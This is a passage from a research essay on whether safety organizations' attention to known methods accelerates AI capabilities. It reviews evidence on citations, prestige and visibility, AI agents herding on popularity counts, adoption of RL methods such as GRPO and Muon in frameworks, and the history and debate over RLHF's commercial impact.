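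Before the appointments, citations to the two groups followed almost identical trends. Afterward, the neighbors received about 7% fewer citations a year than expected, and their citations never recovered. The loss was greatest for recent papers, and papers at least seven years old showed none. When Reschke and colleagues compared papers from fields of similar size, the loss was still about 6%, which makes it less likely that it occurred just because the winners' fields were past their peak.

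Some of the citations the neighbors lost presumably went to the winner, since neighbors lost most where the winner's papers did best. But other scientists also seem to have moved away from the subject. Citations from papers on the same narrow subject fell more than two and a half times as much as citations from papers elsewhere, and the papers that still cited the neighbors had less in common with them than before. Reschke and colleagues suggest that scientists treat the area as the winner's territory and look for credit somewhere else. Banerjee's model of competition for credit predicts something similar.

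This does not necessarily contradict the prize study. Jin and colleagues counted everyone working on a broad topic, while Reschke and colleagues followed a few dozen papers around each winning one. Scientists could move into the topic in large numbers and still avoid the winner's specific area within it.

However, the award *raised* citations to the neighbors in the least cited 20% to 30% of fields, and in those whose papers appeared in the least prominent journals. Reschke and colleagues think that an award to one member of an obscure field gives the whole field credibility that an established field already has. A published method with few users is more like the obscure field, so a respected organization's interest might well draw people to it. The same interest in a popular method might do nothing, or might send academics to less crowded ones. This is limited evidence, because the exception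 comes from a subset of one country's biomedical research and concerns citations to old papers rather than the use of techniques.

### Visibility without prestige

In all these cases, the name both gets a work noticed and leads readers to expect it to be good. Experiments that vary only how many people come across a work can isolate the effect of being noticed.

The best-known example comes from 1978, when a strike stopped *The New York Times* from publishing. Its science journalists kept writing about new findings from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the public never saw the articles. In 1991, Phillips and colleagues used the strike to separate the effect of newspaper coverage from the journalists' skill in picking important research. Thompson and Hanley (2017) recount in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* that published coverage raised a study's first-year citations by 72.8%. One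 strike provides few articles to compare, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Coverage in the *Times* could also do more than publicize a study, since a doctor might take it as a sign that the research mattered.

Thompson and Hanley ran a randomized version with a less prestigious outlet. They had doctoral students write 43 Wikipedia articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover, such as the synthesis of a particular compound. They uploaded a random half in January 2015 and held back the rest. Then they compared the wording of all 43 with that of papers in Elsevier's chemistry journals from before and after the upload.

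Over the following months, the wording of chemists' papers became less similar to that of the articles that stayed offline and slightly more similar to that of the articles on Wikipedia. The difference was 0.033 percentage points on a similarity scale where the average was about 1.5%, a relative change of around 2%. Nearly all of the difference came from papers on closely related subjects. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 scientific papers to some degree, though they scaled up from 41 papers in Elsevier's journals to all chemistry publishing to get that number. They also found that scientific papers cited in the uploaded articles gained citations.

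These topics were already in textbooks and course syllabi, and the articles came from students whose names readers would not have recognized. So known science can spread further when someone puts it where people will come across it. This supports the idea that a lab's interest may work as a reminder. Visibility isn't the only factor, however, because a Wikipedia article also explains its subject, and a clear explanation is useful whoever writes it. The measure is also limited, since a chemist can pick up a phrase without picking up the technique. Thompson and Hanley learned very little from a second round with 45 econometrics articles, because the chemistry pages had drawn more than thirty times as many views.

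Tweeting a paper has much less effect. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024), eleven scientists, who averaged about 15,000 followers at the start, each tweeted roughly ten papers from one journal in their field, at most one a month. Each paper was drawn at random from a set of five, and the scientist did not tweet the other four, which gave 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

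In the five journals with daily figures, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the day after. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment makes a large effect on citations unlikely but does not rule out a small one. By Branch and colleagues' own calculation, they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect a real gain of 12%, and 770 to detect one of 7%. Their data are therefore too weak to establish their conclusion that popular papers get both tweets and citations because they are good, and that the literature resists "attention gaming on social media".

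Other trials have given a mixed picture, which Branch and colleagues summarize:

- A public health journal promoted half of 130 papers on its blog, Facebook and Twitter, and found no significant effect on downloads or citations. Its accounts had only a few hundred followers.
- A trial with 694 papers in cardiology journals reported 12% more citations for those it tweeted. But the journals also made the tweeted papers free to read for a day, and a critic calculated that the result was not significant once one allowed for how unevenly citations fall.
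- Surgeons who tweeted from 13 accounts reported a gain of 3.1 citations per paper after a year, against 0.7 for the controls. An outside reanalysis found no benefit, and the surgeons stand by their result.
- A headache journal went much further with 24 papers, using press releases, graphics, Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Citations rose by 17% and 19% in two databases. In a third the rise was 11% and not significant.

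A neurosurgery journal has since randomly assigned 177 papers to get either one tweet from its official account or none. According to *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* (2024), the tweeted papers averaged 5.35 citations after two years and the others averaged 7.09, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tweets did not raise downloads either.

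The contrast with Wikipedia may partly reflect how many people each intervention reached. Each tweet in the experiment by Branch and colleagues sent an average of 18 people to the paper. The new chemistry articles, or the pages that Wikipedia's editors merged them into, averaged more than 4,400 views a month from people who had gone looking for the subject. A tweet also doesn't commit its writer to anything, whereas a safety organization that gives a method a team and a year's computing budget shows outsiders that it expects the method to be worth the investment. None of these trials tested a signal like that, but they suggest that a passing mention of a method, even from a well-followed account, won't bring in many users.

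Outside experiments, prestige and visibility tend to go together. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) examined 20.9 million papers in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*. The top 50 universities produced 21.3% of the papers and received 31.3% of citations and 30.5% of Twitter coverage, but 42.7% of coverage in newspapers and other mainstream media. A university's rank predicted coverage even after the researchers accounted for a paper's citations and novelty. These are correlations, but they suggest that a famous institution's work reaches people who would not have seen the same work from an obscure one.

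### A head start among AI readers

Something can also become more popular because it is already popular, without anyone's prestige being involved. In the Music Lab experiment (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), people visited a website to listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. Others were in separate groups and could also see how many earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made the hits bigger. It also made them harder to predict, because groups that started with the same songs ended up with different favorites. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

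In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (September 2026), Chupilkin tested the same idea with AI agents instead of people and economics papers instead of songs. Each agent was a fresh copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025 and chose as many as it would want to read in full. The first experiment had ten communities of 100 agents each, who chose one after another. In five communities, the agents knew nothing about one another's choices. In the other five, they saw how many earlier agents had picked each paper.

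Agents who saw the counts chose fewer papers, 14.3 on average against 17.3, and their choices were more alike. Together, the five communities with counts picked 73 different papers, compared with 90 for the five without. The overall ranking of the papers barely changed, so most of the narrowing came from agents concentrating on papers they would have liked anyway. Chance also played a part. When a paper happened to do well among the first ten agents in a community, it kept doing better there than its general appeal could explain, which hardly happened where agents couldn't see the counts.

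To test the role of luck directly, Chupilkin set up twenty more communities of ten agents each, in pairs, using twenty papers of middling appeal. In one community of each pair, ten papers started with five fictitious selections and the other ten started with none. The other community had the reverse, so every paper served as its own control. Agents selected a paper 60% of the time when it had the head start and 14.45% of the time when it didn't. Papers with a head start did better in all ten pairs, and their average lead was slightly wider among the last five agents than among the first five.

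The experiment's design may explain part of this large effect. The first agent in each community saw ten papers with five selections and 104 with none, a much sharper contrast than a scientist sees in a list of search results. The papers also competed with one another, so some of the gap may come from selections lost by papers without a head start, as well as selections gained by the others. The agents could not know that the initial selections were fictitious, but they still should have given them little weight, since an earlier agent was another copy of the same model reading the same abstracts. Students in the urn experiment by Agranov and colleagues similarly copied guesses from people who had seen the same draws, but the effect there was only a few percentage points.

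AI systems such as Co-Scientist and Robin already search the scientific literature and propose hypotheses, and others run experiments and write up the results. If agents like these respond to visible popularity as GPT-5.6 Sol did, a little early interest in a method could have a lasting effect on which methods they investigate. A safety organization could provide that early interest if it showed up in data the agents received, such as citation or download counts. Thousands of copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistake together, whereas human researchers with different tastes might not. Experiments that take little time or money should weaken the effect for agents, as they should for human researchers, but Chupilkin's agents had no tools and couldn't open the papers. They picked a reading list without using any resources, and nobody checked what they would have done with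 it.

The experiment does not show whether prestige draws attention. Chupilkin changed how popular a paper appeared to be, but gave the agents no information about its authors or their institutions. An agent might defer to a famous laboratory even more readily than it deferred to the counts, or it might ignore the name and judge the abstract. Repeating the experiment with a respected laboratory's name attached to a random half of the abstracts could settle this.

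## What do data on the spread of machine-learning methods show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from outside AI, but machine-learning researchers have also left records of how ideas spread, including citation counts and the edit histories of training software. These records mostly concern famous companies, universities and social-media accounts, so they apply to safety organizations only by analogy.

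### Two accounts that share papers

AK and Aran Komatsuzaki post links to new machine-learning papers on X, formerly Twitter, where they have very large audiences. *Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) compared papers the two accounts shared between December 2018 and October 2023 with similar papers they hadn't shared. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for the controls. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

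Each control came from the same venue and year as the shared paper, and was also free to read. It had a similar number of authors, with similar citation records. Within those limits, the researchers paired papers whose titles and abstracts were as close in meaning as possible. They found matches for about three-quarters of the shared papers.

The accounts might simply have picked better papers. Weissburg and colleagues compared conference reviewers' scores, which they could find for 939 pairs, and detected no difference between the two groups. They also used the scores to correct their estimate, reasoning that quality affects both review scores and citations, while a tweet should affect only citations. They therefore used any lead in review scores to estimate how much of the lead in citations came from quality, and removed that part. Before the correction, shared papers were 19 percentage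 points more likely than controls to be in the top half for citations. The corrected estimates were smaller but still above zero.

The accounts probably both increased citations and chose papers that would have been widely cited anyway. Half of the tweets came within a day of the paper's release and 95% within a week, so the accounts can't have waited to see which papers others were citing. But an experienced curator can often guess which papers will be popular. A paper that comes with a useful free model may get ordinary reviews but thousands of users, and controlling for review scores wouldn't correct for that. Weissburg and colleagues also lacked the data to control for the authors' institutions, so some of the citation gap may exist because the accounts liked to share papers from famous laboratories. The randomized tweeting trials, which rule out this kind of selection, found much weaker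 effects, though the accounts they used had far smaller audiences.

Even if AK's posts caused the entire citation gap, that would show only that exposure increases citations. AK shared more than 9,000 papers in under five years, so each post was a weak endorsement.

### Ideas that travel with people

Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, traced five topics through the 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. A department could acquire a topic by hiring someone who already worked on it, or an existing professor could take it up. Of the 241 cases they found, 88 (37%) came through hiring.

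Some of these would occur by chance, since departments hire all the time. Morgan and colleagues therefore shuffled the paper titles among the professors and counted again. For four topics, hiring accounted for significantly more of the spread than in the shuffled data. In mechanism design, a branch of game theory, it accounted for 48% of adoptions, compared with 21% expected by chance. For deep learning, the topic closest to today's capabilities research, the figures were 35% and 34%. Morgan and colleagues suggest that deep learning may have been such a good idea that departments adopted it quickly with or without new hires.

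In 81% of the hiring cases, the topic moved from a more prestigious department to a less prestigious one. This could happen without deference to prestige, because only 12% of computer science professors work somewhere more prestigious than where they trained. Almost anything new hires bring with them will therefore move down the ranking.

Morgan and colleagues then simulated how far an idea would spread from each department. A department with the idea had one chance to pass it along each of its hiring links, and succeeded with probability *p*, which represented the idea's quality. Ideas of equal quality spread further from prestigious departments. This advantage was greatest for low-quality ideas, while high-quality ones spread widely from most departments. Prestigious departments kept their advantage even when ideas could also jump to departments with no hiring connection.

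Prestigious departments have an advantage in this simulation because they train so many of the professors, not because anyone admires them. Just 18 of the 205 departments trained half of the professors. By the same logic, a safety organization whose former employees join capabilities teams could spread a method widely even if those teams had never noticed its research. It would then be influencing capabilities through its staff's skills rather than its visible choices.

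### Contagious phrases

Papers from large technology companies get more citations than most. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that OpenAI's generative AI research averaged 278 citations per paper and Anthropic's averaged 131. In research on safety and reliability, both companies received far more citations than the leading universities.

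None of these figures controls for the quality of the research. Companies can run experiments that others can't afford. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that industry papers on language processing reported nearly three times the computing capacity of other papers, after adjusting for other features of the institutions. Someone who cites an OpenAI paper may therefore be responding to the experiment rather than to OpenAI's name.

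Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, got closer to the question by following phrases instead of papers. They looked for phrases that pass from one abstract to another through citation, and gave each a "meme score":

meme score = frequency × (sticking factor ÷ sparking factor)

The frequency is the share of papers that use the phrase. The sticking factor is the chance that a paper uses the phrase if it cites an earlier paper that used it. The sparking factor is the chance that a paper uses the phrase if it cites no such paper. Suppose that 1% of all papers use a phrase, including 30% of those that cite an earlier paper that used it and 0.5% of the rest. The score is 0.01 × (0.30 ÷ 0.005) = 0.6, well above the 0.25 that Giziński and colleagues required of their top phrases. A common word such as "results" has a low ratio of sticking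 to sparking, because papers use it whatever they cite, though a few such words were frequent enough to make the list.

To see whether the source matters, the researchers recalculated the sticking factor separately for papers from universities, large technology companies, other companies, and mixed teams. Across all phrases, they found no significant difference between universities and large technology companies. But the same phrase stuck better when the cited paper came from a large technology company than when it came from any other group.

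The comparison of identical phrases is more relevant here because it resembles a case where a famous group and an obscure one have both worked on a known method. It suggests that readers are more likely to pick up an idea from the famous group. But the famous group may have had better results, and some of the papers repeating its phrases may be its own follow-ups. Giziński and colleagues conclude that talk of Big Tech dominating AI research is too simple. Their data end in 2020 and leave out Anthropic, whose publications the standard indexes don't cover.

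### What gets into the code

Software gives better evidence that a method is in use than a phrase in an abstract does. Many researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, rely on shared open-source frameworks. Once a framework includes a method, its users can often turn it on by changing one setting.

Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, searched the edit histories of seven such frameworks for 1,598 general-purpose training methods proposed between January 2025 and June 2026. Only 37 of these, or 2.3%, had reached any of the frameworks by October 2026.

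Frameworks added some methods almost immediately. Five added GSPO, a method from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, between three and seven days after its paper appeared. Of the 43 other papers that proposed general methods that month, only two had their methods added to any framework.

Pan compared the papers behind 31 included methods from 2025 with 150 randomly chosen papers from the same quarters whose methods no framework had included:

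| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| At least one industry author | 90% | 64% |
| Trained a model of 30 billion parameters or more | 41% | 10% |
| Adjusted a term in the existing training objective | 29% | 9% |
| Set out to fix a specific training failure | 84% | 70% |
| Released training code | 44% | 44% |

Papers with an industry author are clearly more likely to be included, but so are papers with evidence from large models, and large companies supply both. Among papers with an industry author, 40% of the included ones involved training a large model, compared with 12% of the others. Experiment size therefore seems to matter beyond the company's name, although papers with large models may also come from more famous companies.

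The speed of GSPO's adoption suggests the opposite. Outsiders can't have learned much in three days about how a method performs in practice, so framework developers must have relied on the paper, the team's reputation, or both. They could do this because adding a method takes little work. The typical contribution changed 117 lines of code, and only 26 of the 88 accepted contributions came with training results. A team's reputation may well therefore help get its method into a framework, where users can then test it.

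Developers publicly declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the 1,561 methods that no framework included. For 96% of the rejected or ignored methods, nobody had cited the paper in the frameworks' public discussions. Methods apparently go unnoticed far more often than they are rejected, and this is the situation in which a prominent group's interest could make the most difference. In one discussion, developers of the framework TRL also considered whether other frameworks had already added a method, which is the kind of inference that starts an informational cascade.

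Nearly all of these methods were new. Pan's data include two that developers adopted later, and in both cases results seem to have mattered more than who published the method. The Chinese company MiniMax published a method called CISPO in June 2025, and TRL added it later, in an edit named after a large study comparing methods. A developer of Nvidia's framework tried an older correction to a standard training penalty, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. The correction returned a year later as part of a bug fix.

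### Two methods that took off

The history of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, fits the claim more closely. The usual algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward the model will earn, then reinforces outputs that earn more than predicted. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published GRPO, which needs no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If correct answers earn one point and wrong ones earn zero, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answers score above that average, so training makes answers like them more likely.

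DeepSeek first used GRPO on a mathematics model that had already learned from worked examples. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek next applied GRPO directly to a general base model, with simple automatic rewards for accuracy and format. It then added a small amount of human-designed data to produce DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025. According to Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the algorithm became popular mainly through its use in open reasoning models like R1.

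So a method that had been public since the previous year spread widely after a prominent lab used it. But R1 was also an impressive result, and researchers' later choices suggest that they cared about results. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the attempts to reproduce the model. Open-Reasoner-Zero chose PPO over GRPO and found PPO stable. In another comparison, GRPO came last of three algorithms. Light-R1 reported large gains from GRPO. *R-Search* (2025), which trains models to use a search engine, tried both PPO and GRPO and recommended GRPO because it learned faster and usually scored higher.

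That teams ran these comparisons suggests DeepSeek's reputation alone did not settle their choice of method. R1's success seems to have led them to try GRPO, and they then used the results to decide whether to keep it. The published comparisons may overstate the role of testing, though, because teams that copied DeepSeek's recipe without testing alternatives had no comparison to publish. Wolfe calls GRPO the most common choice for open reasoning models, even though the early comparisons were mixed. Good free software and the compute saved by dropping the critic could explain its popularity, but so could imitation.

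Muon is a better parallel because the company that made it prominent did not invent it. Muon is an optimizer, the rule for updating a model's weights at each training step. AdamW, the default for nearly a decade, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the change across its different directions, so that a few directions don't dominate. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024.

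Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, then tested Muon on larger models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot's researchers added weight decay, which stops weights from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the updates. They also released a 16-billion-parameter model trained this way. Moonshot later used a variant of Muon for its much larger Kimi K2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the other large models trained with Muon, which it says is claimed to reach the same performance in about half the training steps.

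*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes how a smaller team, which builds Portuguese language models, decided to use Muon. The team had read some published tests of Muon and "anecdotal evidence from large-scale deployments", then ran its own trial on about 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), comparing AdamW alone with a combination of AdamW and Muon. A measure of how erratically training proceeded was 0.191 with AdamW alone and 0.077 with the combination, so the team used the combination for its full training run. Muon's prominent users seem to have influenced the team's decision to test it.

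Moonshot endorsed Muon, supplied evidence from a larger model and improved the method in one publication, so the effect of its name is hard to separate from the effect of its technical work. A safety organization that advertised for engineers with Muon experience would have provided only the endorsement. Neither history shows how many researchers would respond to an endorsement alone.

### Why citations mislead

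Papers often mention methods they don't use. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) estimates that 1.5% of scientific publications use or customize a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, while another 2.5% mention such models only as background. Counting every mention as adoption would therefore more than double the estimated rate of use.

Citations also depend on where a paper appears. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) matched papers at general machine-learning conferences with the most similar papers at language-processing conferences. The papers at the general conferences had about 75% more citations.

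Citations can also shift when a famous group writes about someone else's method. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, studied papers outside computer science that cite AI research. When such a paper came from a leading AI institution, later authors were more likely to cite it in place of the AI work it had drawn on. Similarly, if a safety organization published on an old algorithm, its paper could gain citations and the original could lose them, even if the number of people using the algorithm stayed the same. An observer could then mistake the shift in citations for a change in what researchers do.

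Counting use is harder, especially at the companies where it matters most. Pan read the technical reports for 13 open-weight models (ones whose trained weights anyone can download) with at least 100 billion parameters each. Only six reports described using any of the 13 reinforcement-learning methods most widespread in the frameworks, not counting methods a report had itself introduced. OpenAI's report on its gpt-oss models gave no detail on the subject. Most of the companies trained their models with in-house software, which outsiders can't inspect. Companies that don't release their models' weights usually disclose even less.

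A frontier company could adopt a method because of a safety organization's research and leave no public record of it. Open-source records would not include such cases, so finding no effect in them would be only weak evidence that none exists.

### How to test the claim properly

No published study appears to have tested whether a safety organization's interest in a known method leads capabilities researchers to adopt it. The nearest studies of safety research address other questions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps the links among 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and finds that the two fields are largely separate, but it doesn't trace links to capabilities research. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* examines how much safety papers depend on progress in capabilities, which is the opposite direction of influence.

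A good test would start by finding the date when outsiders could first see the organization's interest. For a paper, this might be the date of an early talk or preprint. Job advertisements and grants would be more useful signals because they contain no results.

Next, the researchers would match each endorsed method with several others that no safety organization had taken up. The matches should have a similar age, purpose, cost and number of users. Pan's findings suggest also matching on the size of the supporting experiments, since this correlates with adoption regardless of who is behind the method.

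Suppose that 20 papers a month use the endorsed method before the signal and 50 do a year later. It is tempting to credit the organization with all 30 extra papers. But if the matched methods rose from 20 to 35 over the same year, the endorsed method would probably have gained about 15 anyway. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

(50 − 20) − (35 − 20) = 15 papers a month

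Economists call this difference-in-differences. It works only if the endorsed method and its matches would have grown equally without the signal. Researchers can partly check this by comparing their growth before the signal. Suppose the endorsed method had risen from 10 to 20 papers in the year before the signal, while its matches had risen from 15 to 20. It was already gaining five more papers a year. If that lead had continued, five of the 15 papers would have come without the organization, and the effect would be only ten papers.

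In *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, Ochiai and Matsuo (2025) estimated that the arrival of deep learning increased publications by 42% in computer vision and 35% in language processing. They treated 2012 as the year it arrived and compared the five years before and after. But in most fields, including those two, deep-learning papers and the comparison papers were on different trends before 2012, so the estimates may include growth that was already under way. The study also examines the arrival of a topic, not an organization's endorsement of one.

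The signal can also draw users away from the matched methods. If those methods would have reached 40 papers a month without it, but five of those papers used the endorsed method instead, the calculation would still give 15, even though the signal gained the endorsed method only ten papers. Researchers could reduce this error by choosing matches that don't compete directly with the endorsed method, but those matches would be less similar to it.

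Researchers should measure how much a method is used, which they could count from framework code, public training configurations and model reports. To separate the effect of the organization's name from that of its results, they could also include equally strong papers by obscure groups on known methods. If adoption rose just as much after those papers, the increase would be due to the results rather than the name. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting models, could be studied this way because several safety organizations took public positions on them.

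The main obstacle to detecting an effect is the small number of cases. In Pan's data, 2.3% of methods were included in a framework. If a safety organization's interest doubled that rate, researchers would need roughly 400 methods taken up by such organizations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with unlimited matched methods for comparison. No safety organization has publicly taken up close to that many. A feasible study would have to pool several organizations and measure each method's monthly use, which can reveal a smaller change than a record of whether a framework includes the method.

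## Did safety work on human feedback speed up commercial AI?

People who argue that safety research has sped up AI most often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety researchers at OpenAI spent years turning it into a practical way to train language models. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF and set off a race among the largest technology companies. People disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, and how soon others would have developed it anyway.

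### How RLHF works

A language model's initial training teaches it to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to do what people ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps.

1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it involves no reinforcement learning.
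2. The model writes between four and nine answers to each of many requests, and contractors rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. The language model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns its scores from comparisons. If two answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

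P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to prefer A or B. If A leads by one point, the chance that people prefer it is 73%, and if it leads by two points, the chance is 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model that chases high scores too hard can end up with answers that score well and read badly. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point:

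reward = r − β × ln(p_new ÷ p_old)

Here p_new is the chance that the model now writes this answer, p_old is the chance that it would have before reinforcement learning, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the model has become ten times as likely to write the answer, the penalty is 2.3β.

Most of the later argument is about how much a company would lose by stopping after supervised fine-tuning.

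### What researchers already knew in 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) usually gets credit for RLHF. Christiano, Leike and their colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, cited concerns that AI systems might pursue objectives that don't match human values. They acknowledged that learning a reward from human feedback and then optimizing it "has been considered previously". Akrour and colleagues had done this in 2012 with people's preferences between whole attempts at a task. Wilson and colleagues had proposed comparing short segments that same year, though they tested the idea on simulated feedback. A system called TAMER had also learned a reward function from people.

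These earlier systems handled only small problems. Akrour and colleagues worked on tasks with at most four degrees of freedom and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. The 2017 team trained deep neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip in each pair. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

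The basic idea of RLHF was already known, but the version that worked at scale was new. A 2019 survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, likewise describes the paper as extending earlier preference-based methods to deep learning.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to had no interest in training AI on human evaluations because they thought it was too expensive to be practical. A respected lab's interest should matter most in roughly this situation, where researchers have neglected a method without much evidence against it. But the 2017 team also showed that a few hours of feedback were enough, so researchers who changed their minds could have been responding to that result rather than to who published it.

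### From video games to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language next. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, who developed OpenAI's early language models, built a prototype on an older type of neural network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reported the team's first results with GPT-2. After the model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons to write in a requested style, people preferred its passages to the original model's 86% of the time. It did less well at summarizing, where it mostly copied whole sentences. The team published its code.

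The next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), gave stronger evidence that training on human feedback was commercially useful. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used it to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers said they were partly motivated by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI, and they released more than 64,000 human comparisons for others to use.

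According to Christiano, this work made the method look ready for production. Some of the team started applying it to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team. In January 2021 OpenAI gave customers an early version of its instruction-following models, trained only on written demonstrations. A year later it made the InstructGPT models the default for customers building software on its language models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called RLHF "an existing technique" and said this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

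The results that Ouyang and colleagues published that March would interest anyone selling a language model. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. The reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for its customers' tasks, OpenAI would get more for its money by spending on alignment than by training larger models.

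This result reflected what people preferred, and the small model had not become more knowledgeable than the large one. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had. RLHF also made the models worse on some academic tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training data back in recovered much of the loss, but the models still did worse than GPT-3 on those tests. Capabilities research also includes work that makes AI more useful, however, and by that standard InstructGPT was a large advance.

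ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT and added conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished its initial training early that year. Anyone could use ChatGPT for free on a web page.

Other developers soon adopted RLHF, including Meta for Llama 2 in 2023 and Google for Gemini. It also grew more important at OpenAI. By 2024, GPT-4's rating in head-to-head comparisons had risen by about 100 points since its release, enough for the newer version to beat the original roughly 64% of the time. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that year, John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, attributed most of the gain to post-training, the stage that includes RLHF.

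Developers have since changed nearly every part of the method. Some train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, and many let AI models make some of the judgments. Since DeepSeek-R1, much reinforcement learning has used tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. In 2026, human preferences are one source of reward among several, and they matter most for qualities that software can't easily check, such as tone and helpfulness. The leading companies reveal too little about their training for outsiders to say how much still depends on human raters.

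### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

Christiano wrote his defense of RLHF research two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can make progress on harder alignment problems. He added that several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also depend on learning from expensive human evaluations. He thought researchers could learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by speculating, but he did not think all progress on RLHF counted as progress on alignment.

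As for the downsides, he thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also thought that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. He added that holding back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change.

In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.2% to 0.4% of four years is three to six days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not the top ten.

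Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted, was baffled and wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, which he estimated had added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

Habryka also recalled earlier arguments with people who worked on RLHF. They had told him that a lack of RLHF probably wasn't holding back commercial AI, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. But they had also said that the work might well not happen without them. If so, they can hardly dismiss its commercial effects now by saying that somebody else would have caused them.

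Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF, and that the benefit of doing it early was starting sooner on the next problem. This position is coherent, but it means that the benefit and the harm both depend on how much earlier RLHF arrived. If the safety team brought it forward by only a few months, the research that builds on it gained only a few months. A long head start for safety research would also have given commercial use a long head start.

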